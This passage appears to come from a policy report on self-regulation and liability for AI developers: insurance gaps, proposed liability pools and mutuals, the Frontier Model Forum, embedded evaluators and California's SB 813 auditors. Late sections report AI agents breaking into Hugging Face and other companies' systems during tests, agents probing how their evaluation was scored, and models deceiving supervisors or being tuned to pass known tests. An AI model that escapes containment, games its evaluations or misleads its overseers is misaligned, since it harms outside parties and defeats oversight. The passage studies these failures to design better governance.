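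Hidden performance is a more plausible explanation. King and Lenox thought that the programme could hide poor performance, because a careless company that adopted the same codes as a careful one looked much the same from outside. The emissions figures were public throughout, but an outsider had to adjust them for toxicity, size and type of plant to see which companies were doing badly, and few people would do that. The audits after 2005 made companies' management easier to verify but had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Having auditors publish each plant's adjusted emissions might have had more effect, but the association did not try this in the period that the studies cover.

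The absence of penalties both before and after 2005 is the most likely explanation for the lack of improvement. The evidence is indirect, because no study compares members that faced penalties with members that did not. The usual comparison is with INPO, whose inspectors had the NRC's backing. King and Lenox mention this comparison but note that nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on coercing the minority that free-ride.

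Penalties would also have needed a rule that a company could clearly break. A member that had promised only "ongoing reduction" could always report some progress, so the association would have had to set emission limits before it could punish anyone.

Expulsion would not have been much of a threat either. A company outside the association could keep selling chemicals, and it still benefited from the association's lobbying and whatever reputation the members earned. Leaving INPO or a shipping club can be expensive, but Responsible Care could not raise a company's premiums or withdraw its insurance cover.

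Nash saw a stronger sanction developing in trade between companies. A manufacturer can resign from a trade association fairly easily, but it can't do without suppliers. The chemical distributors' association told its members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with its code.

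## Proposed liability pools for AI developers

AI developers are in much the same position as the chemical companies after Bhopal. They compete for the same customers, and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all. Several authors have proposed pools in which the other members would have to pay when one of them does serious harm, which Responsible Care did not require. By mid-October 2026 developers did not appear to have formed any such pool, and the cover they could buy on their own was small.

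### The cover on sale in 2026

Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning that it came from policies written without AI in mind. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as placing orders or changing software, with little or no human supervision. If a company's agent harms a customer, the insurer may have to pay under an ordinary liability policy that never mentions AI, despite having charged nothing for the risk.

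Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 the body that writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). Filing an exclusion does not mean an insurer will use it immediately. AIG, one of the largest insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

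A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Some AI policies cover only a named model used for a named purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output, so a strict reading of the black-box exclusion could leave a buyer with very little coverage.

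Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. They have an interest in a high estimate, but even a $50 billion claim would be a thousand times Munich Re's limit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the biggest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

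Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the registration statement for its share offering. It said that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list many remote dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but insurers and brokers agree with this warning.

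Insurers worry less about one large claim than about many at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. They can't price the risk that a fault in a widely used model will cause thousands of claims on the same day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, expects 1% of them to claim in a year, and the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million and almost never more than $140 million. But if 4,000 of the businesses use the same model and it fails, the insurer may owe $4 billion.

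Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that start in the developer's underlying model. A business that suffers such a loss will then try to recover it from the developer, which can't buy enough cover either. Trout and colleagues think private insurers together could bear a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Insurers currently sell far less cover than that to any one developer, so lack of money explains only part of the shortfall.

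The Trump administration has turned to legal liability to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Some industry officials want the government to guarantee the largest liabilities. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to develop a market for AI insurance.

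### Billing the other developers

The simplest proposal, from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), needs no insurer. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. A formula would set each company's share using measures of its riskiness, such as its computing power use, the number of parameters in its models (the values adjusted during training) and its revenue from AI.

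Suppose the formula gives five developers scores of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10. One of the developers with a score of 10 causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $20 billion. The other four split the remaining $80 billion in proportion to their scores, which add up to 90. The developer with a score of 40 pays 40/90 of it, or $35.6 billion, and the others pay $22.2 billion, $13.3 billion and $8.9 billion.

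These sums would give each company a strong reason to care about its rivals' safety. If the small developer had a 1% yearly chance of this accident and better precautions halved that chance, the largest company would save $178 million a year in expected payments. The owner of a single reactor saved only about $24,000 in the comparable nuclear example. A pool of five is more like Indiana's 13 banks than the reactor owners' levy.

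Indiana's branches could also inspect one another and close a badly run member. Friedman leaves such powers to negotiation among the developers. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share alignment tools (software that detects and constrains dangerous behaviour in AI systems). Friedman thinks courts would probably accept such agreements under competition law, but suggests the statute could exempt them explicitly. A developer might accept audits so that it can audit the others, since they could also cost it billions. But it might refuse if it thinks the inspectors will learn its trade secrets, and the proposal would not force it to agree. The other developers would then know as little about it as Ohio's savings institutions knew about Home State.

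The formula is meant to reward safety, but computing power, parameters and revenue mostly measure size. A company that doubled its spending on safety tests would still pay the same share, while one that cut its tests and trained a smaller model would pay less. The FDIC, which Friedman cites as a model, includes examiners' ratings in its formula, and an AI formula would need something similar.

Moral hazard depends on when the other companies in the pool begin to pay. If they pay only after the company at fault has exhausted its own money, that company has as much to lose as it does today. Friedman calls this probably the cleanest solution, but worries that it could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or let a less scrupulous rival buy its assets. The threshold could instead be a fixed sum or a percentage of what the company can pay, or a public authority could decide it.

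A lower threshold can discourage worthwhile precautions. For example, a developer that can pay $300 billion might have a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would remove that risk. If the developer must pay for all the damage, the precaution saves it an expected $2 billion a year and is worth buying. If the other pool members pay everything above $50 billion, the precaution saves the developer only $500 million a year, which is less than it costs.

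Friedman hopes to restore the incentive to be safe by charging safer companies less, but the formula sets what a company owes for other companies' accidents, so a good score doesn't increase what it pays for its own. Two other suggestions are more direct. The other companies' payments could be loans that the company at fault must repay, and the government could deny that company grants and legal protections.

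Friedman also argues that some moral hazard may be useful, because developers that expect recklessness from their peers will press them harder to be careful. Under current law, the public bears the harm from that recklessness and can do little to prevent it. The argument again assumes that developers have some way to press their peers, and it is sound if they do.

Even all the developers together may be unable to pay for the worst disasters. Friedman compares possible AI catastrophes with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Five large developers might be able to pay for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, but one on the scale of the pandemic would bankrupt them all, and the rule would then have the same weakness it was meant to correct.

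The rule also has no effect unless a court first finds the developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely do, the other companies have little reason to worry about paying.

### A compulsory insurer for catastrophes

Trout wants a law that makes developers pay before an accident rather than after one. It would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and would leave routine accidents to the market. It would also forbid pure captives and steer developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

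The mandate is limited to catastrophes because Trout thinks other forces already discourage small failures. For example, a company whose chatbot gives customers wrong refunds loses business. With catastrophes, there is more for insurance to correct, because customers can't judge the chance of a disaster that harms outsiders, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident about rare dangers.

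In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a post republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout (2026) argues for a single insurer because one party's safety measures also benefit others. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner ignores the neighbours' benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money on every house. Likewise, an insurer of all five companies in the opening chapter's example would pay 10 for safety tests that cut its claims by 20, although no single company would build them.

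A single insurer would also avoid a price war in which rivals relax their conditions, which the shipping clubs needed elaborate rules to prevent. But its clients would have nowhere else to go if it overcharged them or rejected a sound safety plan. A mutual reduces the risk of overcharging, because it returns any surplus to the developers that own it. It does less to protect sound safety plans, since a few large members could vote for conditions that suit their own products and burden a smaller rival's.

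Trout considers insurance a better starting point than schemes such as Friedman's, which risk "trying to reinvent the wheel" when insurance is a mature industry whose regulation is more or less a solved problem. Insurance may be the better choice, but its regulation has not been solved everywhere. Ohio's state fund, for example, overcharged employers outside its groups for well over a decade while its own advisers objected.

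The latest version of the idea appears in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026). They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage the risk, and that most cases end in settlements between lawyers instead of expert investigations of what went wrong. Their mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research, combining work that the nuclear industry divides between NEIL and INPO.

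All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is backed by the Lloyd's insurance market and publishes a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Kvist, a co-founder, previously worked at Anthropic. The company could gain if governments required AI insurance or if a mutual adopted its standard. Trout completed the research behind the 2025 proposal before joining and without the company's funding, so the conflict of interest applies more directly to the later work. The conflict does not make the arguments wrong, but readers should give more weight to the parts they can check against other industries.

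### Adding bonds and a government guarantee

Trout and colleagues published a wider plan in July 2026, in a report with 37 authors, including employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, the listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. Trout and colleagues propose a "coverage tower" in which each layer pays after the one below it runs out, but they have not yet set the size of the layers.

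| Part of the tower | Who would pay | When the money is raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | Before an accident |
| Industry mutual | The frontier developers that own it | Mostly before |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Before, with the full sum in a trust |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | After |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers | After, perhaps with charges beforehand |

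The mutual would work with commercial insurers but could not rely on them for most of its money. Because it would have few members, the authors expect it to spend less effort on processing policies and more on preventing accidents.

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer borrow money from investors and keep it if a defined disaster occurs. In return, the investors receive high interest. Their money is held in a trust from the start, so default is not a problem. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that these bonds could cover extreme risks that ordinary insurers refuse, and would compel developers to adopt tougher safety standards.

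The second claim depends on how much investors know. Suppose a bond covers $500 million and investors think the disaster has a 2% yearly chance, so they need about $10 million a year to cover their expected loss. A developer whose own tests suggest a 4% chance would get cover worth $20 million a year for half that price. Investors who suspect this will charge everyone more, and the careful developers will stop issuing bonds, which is another form of adverse selection. Trout and colleagues say the bonds can't replace inspection, because someone still has to measure the risk. The bonds are also expensive and provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

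The government would provide the top layer of coverage, paying losses that nobody else can. In return, it could require security measures, disclosure and a regular fee. It could also run classified tests of whether models help people build weapons or break into computer systems, and give the mutual summary scores that no private evaluator could produce.

Two American precedents have had different financial results. The Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents has brought the government slightly more money than it has cost. The federal programme for terrorism insurance, which began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a straight subsidy, and there is evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster could drive insurers out of the market, as those attacks did. The attacks destroyed about $56 billion in lives and property at 2026 prices, but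 the total loss was closer to $150 billion because people changed their behaviour. Insurers' sudden withdrawal halted large building projects and added to the loss.

A government that charges for its guarantee must estimate what the guarantee is worth. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The first estimates would probably vary widely, but a charge based on a rough estimate distorts developers' choices less than a free guarantee does.

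Another proposal adapts the shipping clubs for companies that use AI, with a separate pool for each industry. Hospitals or freight companies know their own work well enough to judge each other's precautions. But a pool of 200 hospitals that all use the same model is much less diversified than a pool of 200 shipowners with ships on different oceans. If the model had a fault, every member would have a claim, and the pool would have to recover its losses from the developer.

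### Shrinking a share or avoiding the pool

A formula based on computing power and revenue gives a company an incentive to move both outside the pool. In the example of the five developers, the largest had a score of 40 and owed $35.6 billion for its rival's accident. If it first moves half its computing and half its revenue to an affiliate outside the pool, its score falls to 20, and the scores of the four companies sharing the bill add up to 70. It then owes 20/70 of $80 billion, or $22.9 billion, and the other three pay $12.7 billion more between them, although the company and its affiliate together are as dangerous as before.

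A rule on common control, like those Congress wrote for employers and the clubs wrote for shipowners, would stop a developer from using its own subsidiary. The developer could still train models through a partner in which it holds a minority stake, or let a cloud company book the sales and pass back a fee. A formula would probably have to count the computing used to train a model, wherever it took place and whoever paid for it. Parameter counts would be even harder to use, because the developer may be the only party that knows them, and it can divide one model into several smaller ones.

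Thinly capitalised entrants pose the opposite problem, because they have too few assets to move. If a new company with $2 billion trains a powerful model that causes $50 billion of damage, it pays $2 billion and its rivals pay the other $48 billion. If a rival causes a disaster instead, the entrant owes little because its score is so low, and it can avoid paying even that by going bankrupt. If all goes well, the entrant's investors keep the profits.

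The pool could require proof that each member can pay, as the NRC does, or an entry deposit based on the risk. Either would make it harder to start an AI company. If established developers set the terms, they might use them to exclude rivals, and an exemption from competition law for their safety agreements would make this harder to challenge. A public authority could set the capital requirement instead.

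A company can also deliberately stay just outside the definition of a frontier developer. Friedman criticises rules that apply only above a fixed number of parameters, because new designs may reach dangerous capabilities with smaller models. The same objection applies to his own pool if the law uses a fixed threshold for membership. A developer just below the threshold would pay nothing towards other companies' accidents and might receive nothing from the pool for its own.

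Trout and colleagues use a moving definition that covers general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition keeps up with the technology, but it drops models as they age. They say the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be three doublings behind and out of the pool. It can still do everything it could do before, and people who might misuse it may still have access. One remedy is to keep developers liable for every model they released as members, as shipowners stay liable for the years they spent in a club. The definition would also never cover a model that is excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at everything else.

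### A member too large to expel

A mutual's strongest threat is to refuse cover that the law requires, as NEIL could do to a reactor owner. In a pool of five members, carrying out that threat may do too much damage. If the expelled company paid 40% of the pool's income, the remaining four would each have to pay two-thirds more to keep the same total. Thousands of businesses whose products relied on the expelled company's models would also lose service and complain to the government.

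The company knows this and can bargain accordingly. Friedman's reason for sparing some companies from bankruptcy, that they are uniquely placed to prevent future harm, makes the problem worse. If the law adopted it, every developer would have a reason to present itself as indispensable, and the largest would find this easiest. Companies close to the frontier also tend to be the ones that could do the most damage.

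Peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to shut it down. A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would need the backing of a regulator with similar power, or penalties mild enough that its members would impose them.

### One failure for everyone

Developers may use the same cloud providers, the same open-source software or similar training methods, and an attack that works on one model may work on the others. If five pool members each face $30 billion in claims from the same flaw and can each pay only $20 billion, $50 billion in damages goes unpaid and no solvent member remains to cover it.

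Sharing safety tools could have a similar effect. Friedman rightly expects shared liability to encourage such sharing, and a good tool lowers everyone's risk. But if all five members rely on the same monitoring software, a single weakness in it exposes them all. The pool would gain from requiring each member to keep at least one check of its own, even if the shared tool is better on average.

An accident at just one company could also make the others less able to pay. Developers rely heavily on investors' confidence in the industry to raise money, and Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure could sharply reduce the value of AI companies and tighten credit. For example, a developer with little cash that could have raised $40 billion by selling shares before the accident might be able to raise only $10 billion when payment is due. Ohio's savings institutions were in a similar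 position, because the failure that triggered claims on their guarantee also destroyed part of their own assets. This is a strong argument for collecting much of the money in advance and holding it outside the AI industry.

### Expecting the state to pay

Governments usually help after a disaster, even if they said beforehand that they would not. Trout and colleagues say that a government cannot credibly promise not to rescue critical industries or victims, so it is exposed to AI losses whether or not it sets up a guarantee.

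The expectation of government help weakens the rest of the tower. If the members of a mutual expected the government to pay everything above $50 billion, they would vote for a $50 billion limit over a $100 billion one, because the higher limit would raise their premiums and give them little in return. Like the depositors in the farm states, customers who expect compensation also have less reason to ask which developer is careful.

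The law could therefore set the mutual's minimum limit and the charge for cover above it, instead of leaving either to the members. There would still be steady pressure to lower the charge, because developers would gain from every reduction, while taxpayers would hardly notice one until a disaster. Ohio's group discounts survived for years because of the same imbalance.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

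All the proposals except Friedman's rely on insurers to improve their clients' conduct. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they will. In a post on the subject, they cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards but limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Their earlier paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws lessons from cybersecurity. In Trout's summary, cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damning information, which reduced companies' liability but increased the risk of harm.

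After a break-in, an investigator may conclude that the insured company ignored a warning. A written report would help the victims in court and help other companies avoid the same mistake. But the insurer pays the damages, so it saves money if the report never becomes public. An AI insurer could likewise save money if an agent's escape from its restrictions stayed secret. Its premiums would then depend on how well a developer can defend itself in court, and a developer that made its systems safer without improving its legal position would get no discount.

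Schwarcz and the law professor Kenneth Abraham had also argued that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers and encourage box-ticking. Part of the disagreement is about how typical such failures are. Trout replies that insurance reduces harm under certain conditions, especially where companies had too little reason to be careful. In one encouraging American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer. But insurers can learn which habits cause car accidents because accidents are frequent, and AI catastrophes are too rare to learn from in the same way.

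The two sides are closer on the legal incentive than they first appear. Trout calls insurers' preference for legal manoeuvres the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and wants to change the law so that these manoeuvres save insurers less money. Suppose an accident does $1 billion of damage and the developer owes nothing unless a court finds it negligent. Spending $20 million on lawyers to cut the chance of that finding from 50% to 30% would save the insurer an expected $200 million. If the developer must pay whether or not it was negligent, the insurer saves nothing by hiding evidence of negligence and does better to prevent the accident.

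This seems right, but a developer could still have a reason for secrecy, because it could dispute that its model caused the harm and its own records might be the best evidence. Causation will be hardest to establish when a criminal used the model together with other tools. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, and several of the catastrophes Friedman fears begin with someone deliberately using AI to design a pathogen or sabotage a power grid. A mutual could still require members to restrict dangerous requests and check their users, which is more than most cyber insurers can do about an attacker.

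Pricing is also difficult because the technology changes so quickly that claims from two years ago may indicate little about current models. Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests in place of claims data, with testers repeatedly trying to make a system misbehave and insurers charging more for systems that fail more often. An insurer could then charge a careless developer more before anyone was hurt. But developers would have a reason to train their models to pass the tests that set the price, so the insurer would need to change the tests often and keep some secret.

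## Shared safety testing among AI developers

AI developers have no liability pool, but they share safety research, test results and warnings about attacks on their models. An insurer can raise a careless member's premium or refuse to cover that member. But the developers' arrangements are mostly voluntary promises, and in late 2026 a company that broke one risked little more than embarrassment.

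### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director from each of the six companies and none from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok models, or from any Chinese developer. A new member has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety, and intends to contribute, but the criteria set no minimum contribution.

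Industry supports the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn supported a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grantee used its money to write the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research.

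In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members also signed an agreement to exchange information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); attempts to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes.

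The agreement is voluntary. The Forum's update gives no figures for what each member shared and mentions no penalty for a member that shares nothing.

### Testing by the government and by a rival

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department set up a consortium to work out how to test AI systems. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined, including the main American developers. Members contribute staff time, data or tools under research agreements with the government. The consortium can't fine a member or stop it releasing a model.

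The department also tests models itself, at taxpayers' expense, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, many of them before the models' release, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Developers choose whether to give it early access. People involved in the developers' own plans think the centre may lack the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models, according to the Bengali-language Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, which summarises an American report.

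In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models declined much less often but made more mistakes.

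Neither company had a reason to flatter the other, so they learned things that a friendly auditor might have missed or softened. Two companies can also enforce such a deal fairly easily, because if one stops cooperating, the other notices and stops too. In a group of six, it is harder to see who is holding back. But this was a pilot test of models that were already public, and neither company had to repeat it or delay a release because of what its rival found.

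### Outside evaluators and a planned standards body

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator can follow a test from start to finish and see results that the company decides not to publish. A visiting inspector can miss these things, as happened at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

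How much an evaluator learns depends on the terms of access, and the pledges have no law behind them. Anthropic had proposed detailed terms for such a law in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing, quotes them at length. Under Anthropic's proposal:

- The evaluator would see an unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, have access to its most capable models, and receive reasonable answers to relevant questions.
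- It would publish a review that states whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims and whether the developer had good reason to black out parts of the public report.
- It could not reveal confidential information, such as a model's design, but could otherwise publish its concerns freely.
- It would have no financial interest in the developer. The government might fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that none of them depended on one developer for its income.

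Other developers have promised less. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December that each would hire its own external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. A committee of each company's board would aim to review the company's compliance by 31 January 2027. Nobody could enforce the accord in court.

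Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies have not decided whether it would also test models itself.

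The AI companies' model for the new body is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan notes that the new body's enforcement powers have not been set out. If it has none, it will resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

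### One contractor, several developers

Developers that use the same outside tester can suffer from the same mistake. In 2026, during tests run by the same contractor, models from Meta and Google entered the systems of companies that were not involved in the tests.

Suppose a contractor has a 2% chance each year of setting up its tests so badly that a model escapes. If five developers use five different contractors, on average one developer has such an accident every ten years. The average is the same if all five use one contractor, but then all five have the accident at once, and the public has no unaffected developer to turn to.

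A shared contractor does gain experience faster, and when it corrects an error for one client it can correct it for all. The correction helps the other clients only if the contractor tells them what went wrong, which a confidentiality agreement may prevent. The Forum's information-sharing agreement might not help either, because it covers flaws in models, attacks on them and their capabilities, and a contractor's badly isolated test does not clearly fit any of these categories. The developers could require contractors to report serious errors to every client within days.

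### Using others' work and withholding one's own

Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum but are not among the listed supporters of the AI Safety Fund. They may have a fair explanation, since the fund began in 2023, before they joined, and they help to run the Forum. But a company that gives nothing loses very little, because SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, makes it available to safety teams, regulators and academics whether or not their employers have paid.

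The fund is small compared with what the industry raises for computing power. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for this purpose, and even $10 billion is more than 800 times the size of the fund. The difference shows how little developers have been willing to spend on research that rivals can use on equal terms, which fits Trout's suspicion that they underinvest in it. It doesn't show that they neglect safety, because they do most of their safety work in-house.

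Withheld findings are harder to notice than withheld money. If one of six member companies finds a jailbreak that works on all their models, it can fix its own model and say nothing. The other five remain exposed and can't object because they don't know it found anything. An accident at a rival would still hurt the silent company by damaging the whole industry's reputation, but much less than it would hurt the rival.

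Members share information more readily when a common competitor threatens their income. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to exchange information about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Distillation has legitimate uses, but the companies accuse Chinese competitors of using it to copy American models without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites a source who said US officials estimate that this copying costs American companies billions of dollars in profit a year. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese firm DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' capabilities.

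Copying may also be a safety problem, because a copy can lack the original's safeguards. But a company can report an attempt to copy its model without embarrassment, whereas reporting that its own unreleased model gives useful advice on making a pathogen could alarm regulators and customers. The distillation project shows that rivals can share information through the Forum, but it gives little evidence about whether they will share findings that reflect badly on themselves.

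### Sharing minor findings and keeping serious ones

A developer can also appear cooperative while withholding its most important findings. Suppose one member reports 50 jailbreaks that its rivals would probably have found within weeks, but withholds a test result showing that its new model misled the people supervising it. Any score based on the number of reports would rank this member above one that reported a single finding as serious as the one withheld, just as insurance premiums based on reported injuries favour employers that hide injuries.

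Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a test in which a model helped with dangerous virus research could help someone else do that research. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for reporting such tests: some information would go to the public, some only to trusted experts, and some would stay private. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld information because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Anthropic's proposal deals with this by letting evaluators see the full report and comment on what the company removed from the public version.

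Failures that harm outsiders are harder to hide than failures confined to a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Weil attributes the incident to weakened safeguards and a failure to contain the agents during the test. When a model only deceives its testers in a laboratory, there is no outside victim to report it, and the developer may be the only one who knows.

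### Tuning models to known tests

Openness makes a shared test useful but also easy to game. Suppose a model gives helpful answers to 40% of dangerous questions about viruses. If its developer trains it to refuse the 322 questions in the virology test and others worded like them, the model's score falls to nearly zero, but people who word their questions differently still get help almost as often as before.

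A developer could submit a specially trained model for a safety test and release a different one to the public. Meta did this in April 2025 on a public leaderboard that measures popularity rather than safety, by having people vote for the better of two answers. It entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which ranked second. When the leaderboard's operators added the version Meta had released to the public, it ranked 32nd.

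Models may also exploit a test without their developer's involvement. METR, a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A developer that rewards its models for high scores may therefore produce models that look for ways to raise their scores.

Shared safety tests, like tests that set an insurance price, are harder to game if some questions are kept secret and replaced often. OpenAI and Anthropic partly did this in 2025 by testing each other's models with internal tests that the other company had not trained on. But secret tests are expensive to maintain, and each use reveals something about the questions to the developer being tested. Other researchers also can't check whether secret questions are any good. A consortium could publish old questions each year and keep the new ones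 with a small staff who work for none of its members.

### Choosing a lenient verifier

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 813, which creates an official status for AI auditors called "independent verification organisations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose this status. The agency must consider auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the developer's control. It can revoke an auditor's status for reasons including misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive.

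The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and a developer that hires one may choose and pay the verifier. The verifier may charge reasonable market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance. The report doesn't have to include the results of any audit, so the law doesn't stop a developer from trying several verifiers and publishing the best result. If each verifier had a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors were independent, a developer that tried five would have a 41% chance of getting at least one pass for that model.

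Weil compares such verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. Banning fees that depend on results doesn't remove this pressure, because a strict verifier can still lose its client the following year. If it has five clients of equal size, losing one costs it a fifth of its income.

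Part of Weil's criticism of SB 813, written in July 2026 when he believed the bill had failed, concerns an earlier version that protected certified developers from lawsuits. Under that version, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence, not as conclusive. A favourable audit is therefore worth less to a developer, which reduces the incentive to find a lenient verifier and also the incentive to be audited at all.

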